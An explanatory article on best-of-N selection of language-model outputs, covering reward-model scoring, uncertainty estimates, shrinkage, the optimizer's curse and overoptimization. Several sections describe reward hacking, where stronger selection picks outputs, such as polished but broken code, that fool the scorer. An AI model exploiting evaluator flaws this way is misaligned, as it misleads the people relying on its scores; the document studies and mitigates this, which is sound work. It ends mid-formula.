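# Using evaluator uncertainty when choosing the best of several AI outputs

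## Choosing the best of several outputs by score

Best-of-N sampling improves a language model's answers without retraining the model. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, an evaluator scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The evaluator is usually a reward model, a neural network trained on human or other judgments to score outputs. Its scores are estimates, and some are more reliable than others, because the training data may include thousands of answers similar to one candidate and none similar to another. Plain best-of-N ignores this difference, so it picks an answer with an unreliable score of 1.8 over one with a well-supported score of 1.6. Researchers have proposed many remedies, such as subtracting a margin from doubtful scores or ranking candidates by their chance of being the best, and these remedies can pick different answers from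 the same set.

### The procedure

Best-of-N draws N candidate answers independently from the language model. A reward model gives each answer y to the prompt x a score, r(x, y), and the method returns the candidate with the highest score, breaking ties at random. The definition in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) requires only that, for a fixed prompt, answers with higher scores should be preferable to those with lower scores. The score can represent human preference or the correctness of a mathematical solution or computer program.

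*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) splits the procedure into generation and selection, which can fail in different ways. If a single answer is correct with probability 0.1, then 32 draws contain at least one correct answer about 97% of the time. A perfect evaluator would therefore succeed about 97% of the time, but a real one may miss the three or so correct answers among some 29 wrong ones.

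*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that selection cannot make up for a failure of generation, since every returned answer is one that the language model sampled. Selection only changes the probabilities of answers the model would sometimes write anyway. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For best-of-N, it is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

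### Scores from pairwise preferences

A reward model is usually built from a language model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) replaced the layer that produces words with a single output that produces a score. They then trained the network on 46,000 prompts, each with two responses and a label for the better one. On pairs held out from training, their reward models gave the higher score to the response labelled as better 60 to 75% of the time.

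To get from "this one is better" to a number, training needs a formula that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. In the form that Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, use for reward models, the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ is

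P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The formula gives an answer a 50% probability of being preferred if the scores are equal, 73% if it leads by 1, and 88% if it leads by 2. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by lowering the average penalty over all pairs, where the penalty for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

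Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Add any number C(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x, and it cancels:

[r(x, y) + C(x)] − [r(x, y′) + C(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that C(x) can differ from prompt to prompt without changing how well the model fits the preference data. More data of the same kind does not help, because only an additional constraint can determine the values, as the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains. So a score of 3 for an answer about tax law and a score of 1 for a poem do not show that the tax answer is better. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), scores are comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect.

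*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) finds no theoretical reason to compare only answers to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would, in principle, fix the constants for different prompts relative to one another. For best-of-N with one reward model, the constant is harmless because it shifts all N candidates' scores equally, but it can make the median or minimum of several reward models' scores meaningless.

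### Why only the order matters

Applying the same strictly increasing function to every score preserves the candidates' order, so the top candidate stays the same. Shifts, doubling and exponentiation are all examples. Sun and colleagues conclude that a reward model has to recover true quality only up to such a transformation, a property they call order consistency. This is a weaker requirement than predicting preference probabilities correctly, and they show that an ordinary classifier, trained to predict whether an answer wins its comparison, can replace a Bradley–Terry model.

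Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that, for any number N of sampled answers, the expected quality of the winner (the highest-scoring answer) depends on the scores only through their ranks. They also show that if u is the share of the model's answers to the prompt that score below a given answer, the winner's u has density N·u^(N−1), which concentrates near 1 as N grows. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top-scoring 1% of answers nearly half the time. A reward model can therefore rank most answers well and still choose badly if it makes mistakes among the highest-scoring ones.

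A rule that uses both score and uncertainty has to put them on a common scale, so the scores can no longer be rescaled freely. Suppose one candidate scores 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.8 and another scores 1.5 with an uncertainty of 0.1. Score minus uncertainty gives 1.2 and 1.4, so the second wins. Multiplying only the scores by ten would not change the choice under plain best-of-N, but here it gives 19.2 and 14.9, so the first wins. Multiplying the uncertainties by ten as well would restore the original choice, but there is no such simple fix for nonlinear transformations of the scores.

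Even with averaging, which answer wins depends on the scale of the scores. If two reward models give one answer scores of 1 and 5, and both give another answer 2.5, the first answer has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. Averaging the logarithms of the scores instead puts the second answer ahead, 0.92 against 0.80, although each reward model still ranks the two answers in the same order.

Subtracting uncertainty from each candidate's score changes which candidate is chosen only if the uncertainty differs between candidates by enough to outweigh the gap in their scores.

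### Doubt about quality and disagreement between people

An evaluator can be unsure about an answer in two senses. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about an output's true quality that more or better evaluation data could reduce. The other kind comes from disagreement among people, which remains however much data anyone collects. Coste and colleagues cite agreement rates between human annotators of 60 to 75%, and in some experiments they randomly flipped the labels on a quarter of their training pairs to imitate this disagreement. Random flips may be too simple an imitation, because *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that in two datasets with repeated human ratings, opinions often fall into separate clusters or opposite camps instead of scattering a little around an average.

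The Bradley–Terry formula makes it easy to confuse disagreement among annotators with the reward model's uncertainty. Sun and colleagues interpret the formula to mean that each annotator has a fixed, somewhat biased view of every answer, and that the only randomness is in which annotator gets the pair. Under this interpretation, a predicted 73% is the share of annotators who would choose the answer, not a measure of the reward model's confidence.

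*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses a standard decomposition to separate disagreement between people from uncertainty about which reward model is right. The total variance of a predicted choice is the variance between plausible models plus the average variance within each model. If two equally plausible models both give y a 50% chance of beating y′, the total variance is 0.25, and all of it comes from disagreement between people. If one model gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50% and the total variance is still 0.25, but about 0.20 of it comes from not knowing which model is right, and more data would settle that.

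Marking down an answer for epistemic uncertainty requires a different justification from marking it down because readers disagree about it. The former hedges against the evaluator's errors, while the latter is a judgment about whose taste should count and will favour bland answers over ones that half the readers love. If true quality means the average reader's opinion, the quality of a controversial answer can still be known precisely. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the two separately, from disagreement between learned models and from disagreement between annotators, but then combines them into a single adjusted score, which requires a justification for each.

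Researchers estimate uncertainty in four main ways:

- Ensembles: train several reward models, for instance with different random seeds, and take the spread of their scores.
- Bayesian approximations: fit a normal distribution around the best values of some of the network's weights, often just its last layer, and compute how much the score varies under it.
- A predicted mean and spread: have the network output two numbers per answer, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does on data with several annotations per comparison.
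- Distance from familiar data: treat an answer as uncertain if it lies far from the answers the evaluator knows, the approach behind *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

Of these methods, a predicted spread mostly captures noise and disagreement in the labels, while the other three aim at epistemic uncertainty. None is clearly best. *RewardUQ* compares two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, and a Bayesian last layer. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but worse than an ensemble on one of the three training sets. Methods that keep the starting network frozen did much better when that network was already a reward model. The comparison scores the uncertainty estimates themselves, so it doesn't show which of them would improve a best-of-N choice.

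### Overoptimization

Best-of-N selects the answer with the highest score, and an answer can score highly because the evaluator erred in its favour. A larger N can therefore do harm, though it might not if the evaluator were merely imprecise. In overoptimization, stronger selection keeps raising the evaluator's score while true quality falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human labels in the necessary numbers would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by proxy score and looked up the gold score. Writing d for the square root of log N − (N − 1)/N, they found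 that the gain in gold score followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve climbs, peaks at d = α/(2β) and comes down again. They chose this form from data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, N up to 8,192 and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the peak rises roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this quantity only from 2.5 to 3.6, so collecting more preference data is an expensive way to raise the peak. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fits almost as well (it explains 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2%), so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that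 it flattens.

Yano and colleagues show how the downturn can arise even when the evaluator is right on average. Let the scores of correct and wrong answers both follow normal distributions, with a higher mean for the correct ones but a wider spread for the wrong ones. With few candidates the means decide. With many, the top score comes from far out in the tails, and the wider distribution reaches further. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

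N = exp(gap in means² / (2 × gap in spreads²)).

With a gap of 1 in the means and 0.5 in the spreads, that is about 7 candidates. If the gap in spreads is halved, it is about 3,000. An uncertainty measure could help if it is larger for the wrong answers with inflated scores, but not if the evaluator is confidently wrong about them.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 current reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, 65 combinations in all. The answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. With one of these reward models, correctness peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by about 6 percentage points by N = 32. With three others, choosing between even two candidates lowered correctness, and the loss was as much as 17 points at N = 32. But the test had only 32 answers per prompt, so it cannot rule out a decline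 at larger N in the other 59 combinations.

### Three candidates

In a small example for comparing selection rules, an evaluator has examined three candidate answers to one prompt. For each answer, the evaluator has a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the answer's true quality given the evidence. The three posteriors are normal and independent. Their spread is epistemic, meaning it reflects what the evaluator does not know rather than how much readers differ. Unlike raw reward-model scores, the numbers are in units of true quality.

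| Candidate | Posterior mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Choosing by the highest mean gives C, but C has about a 12% chance of being worse than zero, compared with 0.4% for B and almost none for A. Someone asking about a drug dose, where an answer below zero might do real harm, could reasonably choose B, or even A, and accept lower expected quality to reduce that risk.

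## Expected quality and when the score order already gives it

Picking C, the candidate with the highest posterior mean, gives the best average quality if the user receives one answer, nobody learns anything useful from the choice, and the numbers measure quality on the scale that matters. Under these conditions, there is no reason to penalize uncertainty further. But a raw score is usually not a posterior mean, and converting raw scores to posterior means can change which candidate ranks first.

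### The argument for the highest posterior mean

Let qᵢ be the true quality of candidate i, and let D be everything the evaluator has observed about the candidates. Given D, picking candidate i gives an average quality of E[qᵢ | D], its posterior mean, so no rule using D can do better than picking the candidate with the highest posterior mean. Because this is true for every D, the same rule also gives the best average over all prompts. This comparison doesn't use the standard deviations or the correlations between candidates. Over a thousand prompts with candidates like A, B and C, choosing B instead of C loses about 200 units of quality, or 0.2 per prompt.

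The argument assumes that the user sees one answer. If the user sees two and can tell which is better, only the better one counts, and a doubtful candidate with some chance of being excellent becomes more valuable. *Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits* (2026), which studies repeated choices among uncertain options, gives the formula for normal posteriors. Adding candidate i to candidate j raises the expected quality of the better one by

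σφ(δ/σ) + δΦ(δ/σ),

where δ is the mean of i minus the mean of j, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between their qualities, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative probability. Showing B and C together gives an expected best of 2.35. A fourth candidate with a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 2 looks worse than B, but showing it with C gives 2.61. With only one answer to show, there would be no reason to pick it.

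An output of uncertain quality can also be worth choosing when the result will inform later choices. *PRISM* (2026), a method for improving chip designs, uses an ensemble to predict which rewrites of a design will perform well, then sends a few to a synthesis tool that measures the result. Disagreement within the ensemble raises a rewrite's priority, which keeps the search from getting stuck on one style of rewrite. A person who asks a chatbot one question doesn't get this benefit from an answer of uncertain quality, but a company that collects ratings on the answers it shows might.

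The scale matters because the average of a curved function differs from the function of the average. *ThinkPrior* (2026) deals with this when choosing practice problems for training a language model. A problem is useful if a group of G attempts includes both successes and failures. At a success rate of p, the probability of this is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts and a success rate known to be 0.5, that is 0.99. If the success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, its average is still 0.5, but the problem's expected usefulness is only 0.78, because at rates near 0 or 1 the attempts will probably all fail or all succeed. An evaluator of medical answers likewise has to convert quality into benefit and harm before averaging.

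John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms ranks the gambles by their average value on some scale. The most disputed axiom, independence, requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it when both are mixed with the same third gamble. The resulting scale already includes any dislike of risk, so a separate penalty for uncertainty would count that dislike twice.

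### From a score to a posterior mean

Suppose that, before scoring, the qualities of a model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². The evaluator's score is s = q + ε, where the noise ε is normal with mean 0 and variance v. Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities, so

log posterior = −(q − m)²/(2τ²) − (s − q)²/(2v) + constant.

This is quadratic in q, which makes the posterior normal, with its mean at the peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives (m − q)/τ² + (s − q)/v = 0, and solving for q gives

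posterior mean = m + b(s − m), where b = τ²/(τ² + v).

The factor b lies between 0 and 1 and pulls each score toward the prior mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. Noisier scores have a smaller b, so they shrink more.

Take a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1. One answer has a raw score of 1.5 with noise variance 0.25, and another has a raw score of 2.0 with noise variance 1:

| Raw score | Noise variance | b | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
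|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The order reverses, even without risk aversion. The second answer still has about a 41% chance of being the better one, but its high score is more likely to be partly due to luck. It would need a raw score above 2.4 to rank first.

Shrinkage helps an uncertain candidate when its score is below average. With raw scores of −1.5 and −2.0 and the same noise variances, the posterior means are −1.2 and −1.0, so the noisier answer moves ahead because its low score is less reliable. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty would have lowered it further. The two approaches tend to agree in best-of-N only because the contenders nearly always score above average.

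If every candidate has the same noise variance, b is the same for all of them and the order never changes. Scores of 1.5 and 2.0, both with noise variance 1, become 0.75 and 1.0, which halves the gap but keeps the same winner. Better measurement can also undo a reversal. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) uses the same formula for repeated measurements, dividing the noise variance by R when there are R independent measurements. If four independent scorings of the second answer still averaged 2.0, its noise variance would drop to 0.25, its posterior mean would rise to 1.6, and it would win again.

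### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates favours options that were overestimated, so the winner usually turns out worse than its estimate. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. It happens even if every estimate is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on their paper, gives the standard example of three options that are all truly worth 0, with estimation errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85. With 30 options, it averages about 2.

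The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values lie a fixed gap apart, and later found a programming error that had made the disappointment look too small. At a gap of 1, for example, they had printed 0.22 instead of 0.54. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007) has the right figures:

| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
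|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment is greatest in the top row, where all the options are equally good and no choice is worse than another. An inflated estimate is therefore a different problem from a bad choice. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the two for companies that test several versions of a product and launch the best performer. Suppose the first version has a true effect of 1.0 and an estimate of 1.1, while the second has a true effect of 0.7 and an estimate of 1.3. The company launches the second version and overestimates its effect by 0.6. Its regret, meaning what it loses by not launching the better version, is 0.3. Lowering the estimate from 1.3 to 0.9 after the launch doesn't reduce the regret, because regret depends only on which version the company launches.

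In their simulations, choosing by the uncorrected averages worked best whenever the versions really differed, although other methods often estimated the winner's effect better. One such method, cross-fitting, picks the winner on one part of the data and measures its effect on another, which leaves less data for picking. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, also keep the choice of winner unchanged. They compute a confidence interval for the winner's true value, with a correction that shrinks as its lead over its competitors grows.

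The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he says that the optimizer's decisions are not bad, but a naive estimate of their value is too optimistic. That is right when all the estimates are equally noisy. Otherwise the curse also distorts the choice, because noisier options come out on top more often than their quality justifies. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled accurately. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of those nine labels reads 60, so picking the box with the highest label yields 45 coins instead of 50.

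Smith and Winkler's remedy addresses both problems. They combine each estimate with a prior and then "rank and choose among alternatives based on the posterior means". A posterior mean is the average of a candidate's true quality given all the scores, so it already accounts for which candidate scored highest. If the prior and the noise model are right, the winner's posterior mean needs no further correction.

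### Which scale and which prior

Somebody has to choose the scale and the prior, and the winner may depend on both. In the shrinkage example, the first answer has the higher posterior mean, 1.2 against 1.0. But if only answers with a quality above 2 are useful, the second answer should win, because its wider posterior gives it a 7.9% chance of being useful, against 3.7% for the first.

If an answer is either correct or wrong, scoring these as 1 and 0 makes the posterior mean the probability that the answer is correct. Any other two numbers give the same ranking as long as "correct" gets the higher one. For graded quality, someone has to decide how many small improvements would make up for one serious failure. A rule that trades the mean against the spread also involves this judgment, but less explicitly. The judgment is unnecessary when the noise is normal and equal across answers, because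 the answer with the higher mean is then also more likely to exceed any given threshold.

One can work out how wrong the prior would have to be to change the winner. In the example, the reversal holds for any prior variance below 2 if the prior mean is 0, and for any prior mean below 0.67 if the prior variance is 1. Someone who knows only that typical answers score around 0 and rarely exceed 2 can therefore pick the winner.

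The candidates' scores can also be used to estimate the prior, because the candidates are all draws from one model for one prompt. The variance of the scores is roughly τ² plus the average noise variance, so subtracting the average noise variance gives an estimate of τ². *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving prompts by trial and error, similarly estimates the prior from its trials. The average effect of a change was +1.02%, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects was 1.88%, and the typical standard error was 3.05%. These numbers give a b of about 0.28, so a change that seemed to help by 5% probably helped by about 2.1%.

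A wrong model of the errors is a more serious problem than a vague prior. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. A standard method that used one predictive model both to choose the assignment and to estimate its benefit reported employment gains of around 60%. They also show that regularization, which pulls uncertain predictions toward a default much as shrinkage does, can itself create large false gains, even when the choice and the estimate use separate data. A reward model that overrates long answers poses the same danger. Every member of an ensemble may share this bias, and then their disagreement won't reveal it, but comparing scores with known true quality will.

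### Quality at each score quantile

Gui and colleagues make that comparison in a form suited to best-of-N. As before, u is the share of the model's answers to a prompt that score below a given answer, and the winner's u has density N·u^(N−1). If Q(u) is the average true quality of the answers at position u, the expected quality of the winner is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

If Q never falls as u rises, the highest-scoring candidate also has the highest expected quality given its score, and a larger N cannot lower the expected quality of the chosen candidate. If Q falls somewhere, a chooser who knew Q would sometimes prefer a lower-scoring candidate.

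Suppose the lower half of the answers by score are all wrong, those between the 50th and 99th percentiles are all correct, and the top 1% are all wrong. Then the success rate when choosing the highest-scoring of N answers is V(N) = 0.99^N − 0.5^N. It rises from 49% with one answer to 93% with six, then falls to 53% with 64 and to under 1% with 500. But a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one 98% of the time, so this evaluator would look excellent on an ordinary accuracy test.

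Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, introduced the quantile set-up that Gui and colleagues build on. They state that true quality can change direction at most once as N grows, for any bounded measure of quality. That is too strong. Make the top 0.01% of answers correct in the example above, and the success rate rises to 93%, drops to about 6% at N = 500, and is back at 99% by N = 50,000. Gui and colleagues prove a safer version, in which V(N) has at most as many turning points as Q. Their proof starts from the gain that one more candidate brings:

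V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

A new candidate changes the choice only if it scores higher than the current winner. The weight u^N (1 − u) is the probability that the current winner lies below position u and the new candidate above it, and it peaks at u = N/(N + 1). The effect of going from 99 candidates to 100 therefore depends mostly on whether quality rises or falls with score around the 99th percentile. If Q has a single peak, so does V, and it is safe to stop at the first N where an extra candidate no longer helps.

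Estimating V(N) requires one pool of scored answers whose quality is known. *V-STaR* (2024), which trains models to check reasoning, averages over all subsets of size N instead of drawing candidates repeatedly. In a pool of K answers, the answer with the j-th lowest score has the highest score in C(j − 1, N − 1) of the C(K, N) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If four answers, in ascending order of score, are wrong, correct, correct and wrong, best-of-2 picks a correct answer half the time, best-of-3 a quarter of the time and best-of-4 never.

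### How the tail of the errors sets the limit

Whether Q falls near the top depends on how the evaluator errs. Gui and colleagues prove that a higher score always means at least as high an expected quality, whatever the prior, if the noise is independent of quality, has the same distribution for every answer and is log-concave. Log-concave means that the logarithm of the noise density never bends upward. Normal noise has this property, and so does Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides. Moving from a score s to a higher score s′ multiplies the posterior weight of quality r by p(s′ − r)/p(s − r), where p is the noise density. Under log-concavity this ratio never falls as r increases, so a higher score never shifts weight toward lower quality. The result therefore holds on any increasing scale of quality, and nobody has to choose one. It extends the equal-noise case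 of shrinkage to priors that are not normal.

Log-concavity is also necessary. If the noise distribution is not log-concave, then for some mix of good and bad answers, a higher score means lower expected quality over part of the range.

An extreme score can come from high quality or a large error. If we assume the answer is one unit better, the error needed to explain the score is one unit smaller. How much more plausible this makes the explanation depends on how steeply the logarithm of the noise density falls at errors of that size. Under normal noise, it falls more and more steeply as errors grow, so high quality becomes the only credible explanation. Under Laplace noise, the slope is constant. Student-t noise produces extreme values far more often, and the slope fades toward zero, so an enormous error becomes nearly as plausible as a slightly smaller one.

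Say half the answers are correct, with quality 1, and the rest are wrong, with quality 0. With noise of unit scale, the probability that an answer is correct given its score is:

| Score | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Student-t noise (ν = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

As N grows, the winner's score rises, which corresponds to moving down the table. If quality has an upper limit, the winner's expected quality slowly approaches that limit under normal noise. Under Laplace noise it levels off between the average and the limit, and under heavy-tailed noise it eventually is no better than that of a random pick. Student-t noise has heavier tails when its parameter ν is smaller. For pools in which half the outputs are correct, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 5 for ν = 1, 11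 for ν = 3 and 22 to 24 for ν = 5. The size of the noise hardly changes the best N.

Heavy tails can also go undetected when N is small. If one score in 10,000 has heavy-tailed noise and the rest have normal noise, the effect on the success rate at N = 32 is at most 0.3 percentage points, but as N grows, the rare bad scores eventually determine which output is chosen. Therefore, no experiment with 32 candidates can show that choosing from 10,000 would be safe.

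Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso had already proved a related result for picking answers above a score threshold in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). As the threshold rises, average true quality falls back to that of an unselected answer if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If the error has light tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. They then examined the scores of two reward models. One of them, the 7-billion-parameter Starling, gave scores that looked roughly normal on 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. This is reassuring, but both models are older, and one can only guess at the distribution of errors from the distribution of scores. Kwa and colleagues also think that error and quality are probably not independent in practice.

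### Noise that is largest for bad answers

Even normal noise can make best-of-N choose badly when the noise depends on quality. Gui and colleagues show that if the noise is normal and its standard deviation σ(r) is largest at one quality level, the highest scores come overwhelmingly from answers at that level. The log-likelihood of a large score s includes the term −s²/(2σ(r)²), while quality enters only through a term proportional to s, so for large scores the spread matters more than the quality. If the noisiest answers are worse than average, best-of-N does worse than random selection.

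Suppose correct and wrong answers are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for wrong ones. An answer that scores 1.3 is correct with probability 80%, but the probability falls to 67% at a score of 2 and 6% at a score of 3. Yano and colleagues' formula for when wrong answers overtake correct ones compares the tails of the two distributions in the same way. Shrinking each score according to its own noise variance would help if the evaluator could tell which scores are noisy. Here the noise depends on whether the answer is correct, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out, so the practical remedy is to estimate Q from labelled answers.

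Real scores show unequal spreads. *UniScale* (2026), a system for dividing computing effort between models, examined 105,840 scores from a verifier, a model that checks answers. Correct answers averaged 0.88 and clustered near 1, while the scores of wrong answers were widely spread. This difference alone does not mean that choosing the top score will fail at large N, because wrong answers cannot score far above the cluster of correct ones. The chance that a top-scoring answer is correct depends on how common correct and wrong answers are among the very highest scores, so a wide spread among lower scores does no harm.

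### Simulations

Gui and colleagues tested the theory on 162 combinations of quality distribution, noise type and correlation between score and quality, each with 20,000 sets of up to 512 candidates. In the main group of 54, quality was uniform with a standard deviation of 1. The selected candidate's quality clearly fell before N reached 512 in 24 of these combinations. These were all the ones with Student-t noise at ν = 6 or below, across all six correlations. Quality kept rising in another 20, and in the remaining 10 it levelled off or the result was unclear. Neither normal nor Laplace noise produced a decline.

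A better evaluator delayed the decline but did not prevent it. At ν = 2.5, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30. At ν = 30, quality was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

In twelve further simulations, the noise was normally distributed and grew or shrank with answer quality. In the six where the best answers had the noisiest scores, the chosen answer's quality was highest at N = 512. In the six where the worst answers had the noisiest scores, quality fell in four as N grew. The largest fall was 1.94. No answer could be more than 1.73 better than average, so best-of-512 was worse than a random pick in that simulation. In one of the four simulations where quality fell, the evaluator still ordered 83% of pairs correctly. Quality did not fall in a further test where the noise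 was equally large for the very best and the very worst answers.

These simulations confirm that the mathematics works at realistic values of N. Which kind of noise real reward models have is a separate question.

### Public answer pools

Gui and colleagues tested 13 real reward models on PPE, a public collection of answers that four language models from 2024 wrote to about 500 prompts per task. In six of the 65 pairings of reward model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. All six involved MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. For the highest-scoring sixteenth, the same six pairings failed, along with one on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

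The wrong programs that scored highest in these six pairings looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to parse without errors, define the requested function and describe it. They were less likely to contain examples or checks. This pattern is consistent with a reward model that scores tidy presentation as if it were working code, but it does not prove that this is the cause.

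A conventional accuracy test would have caught the six failures in the code tasks. The six reward models gave the correct program the higher score in only 39% to 54% of comparisons, which is close to guessing or worse. The theory allows failures that are harder to detect. In the simulations, an evaluator could order most pairs correctly and still fail among the highest-scored outputs.

In a separate experiment, four reward models scored 256 answers per problem on two sets of mathematics problems. Correctness did not clearly decline on either set when the reward models saw both question and answer. When one of them, Tulu-3 8B, saw only the answer, correctness on the MATH problems peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. The clear decline disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question and the usual chat format stayed in place, so the missing question alone does not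 explain it. Presenting the answer as if the user had written it probably contributed.

### Capping the number of candidates

Labelled answers can also be used to choose how many candidates to draw. Gui and colleagues split the prompts of each PPE pairing in half. If the top eighth of answers in one half were worse than average, they picked the N from 1 to 32 that did best in that half and tested it on the other half. Otherwise they kept N = 32. They then swapped the halves, which gave 130 tests.

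The cap that worked best on one half clearly improved results on the other half in nine of the 130 tests, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA. Compared with always using 32 candidates, the procedure raised correctness by 0.9 percentage points over all 65 pairings and by 9.2 points over the six failing pairings. A softer rule, which picks at random among all 32 candidates but favours higher ranks, did about as well, with gains of 0.7 and 9.2 points. The quality of the top eighth was a slightly better predictor of where a cap would help than ordinary pairwise accuracy, but the difference was within the margin of error.

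In four of the six failing pairings the best N was 1, which means not using the reward model at all. Under the expected-quality argument, one could instead use the same labels to choose the candidate at the position where the estimated Q is highest, even if that is not the top. For the reward model that was right in only 39% of comparisons, preferring the lower score would have been right in about 61%.

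Either remedy needs labelled answers from the language model that will be used, because the same reward model can rank one model's answers well and another's badly. When Eurus-RM-7B scored programs, Llama 3 8B's top-scoring programs were correct 13 percentage points more often than its average program, while Claude 3 Haiku's were correct 13 points less often than its average.

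## Subtracting a margin for uncertainty

A common way to let uncertainty affect the choice is to subtract a margin from each candidate's score and pick the highest result. If a candidate has an estimated quality m and a standard deviation s, its adjusted score is

m − λs,

where the penalty weight λ sets the price of uncertainty. Statisticians call this number a lower confidence bound, because true quality probably lies above it. For the three candidates with posterior means of 1.0, 1.6 and 1.8, it comes to:

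| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −1.20 |

C leads B by 0.2 in mean and has a standard deviation 0.9 larger, so B overtakes C at λ = 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. A overtakes B at λ = 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The value of λ therefore determines which answer the rule selects, and anyone who uses the rule needs a reason for the value they choose.

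Subtracting a margin from a raw score can raise average quality because it partly corrects for noise, as shrinkage does. In the shrinkage example, the raw scores are 1.5 and 2.0 and the noise standard deviations are 0.5 and 1, so any λ above 1 puts the first answer ahead, as shrinkage does. Once the scores are posterior means, a margin can only lower average quality, so it must be justified by some other goal.

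### Risk aversion penalizes the variance

One such goal is to avoid bad answers even at some cost to the average. Suppose the benefit of an answer of quality q is −exp(−aq). This function rises with quality, but each extra unit adds less than the one before, and a larger a means a stronger aversion to risk. With a = 1, for example, someone would accept a coin flip that might cost 0.5 only if it might also gain at least 1.05. For a normal posterior the average benefit is

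E[−exp(−aq)] = −exp(−am + a²s²/2),

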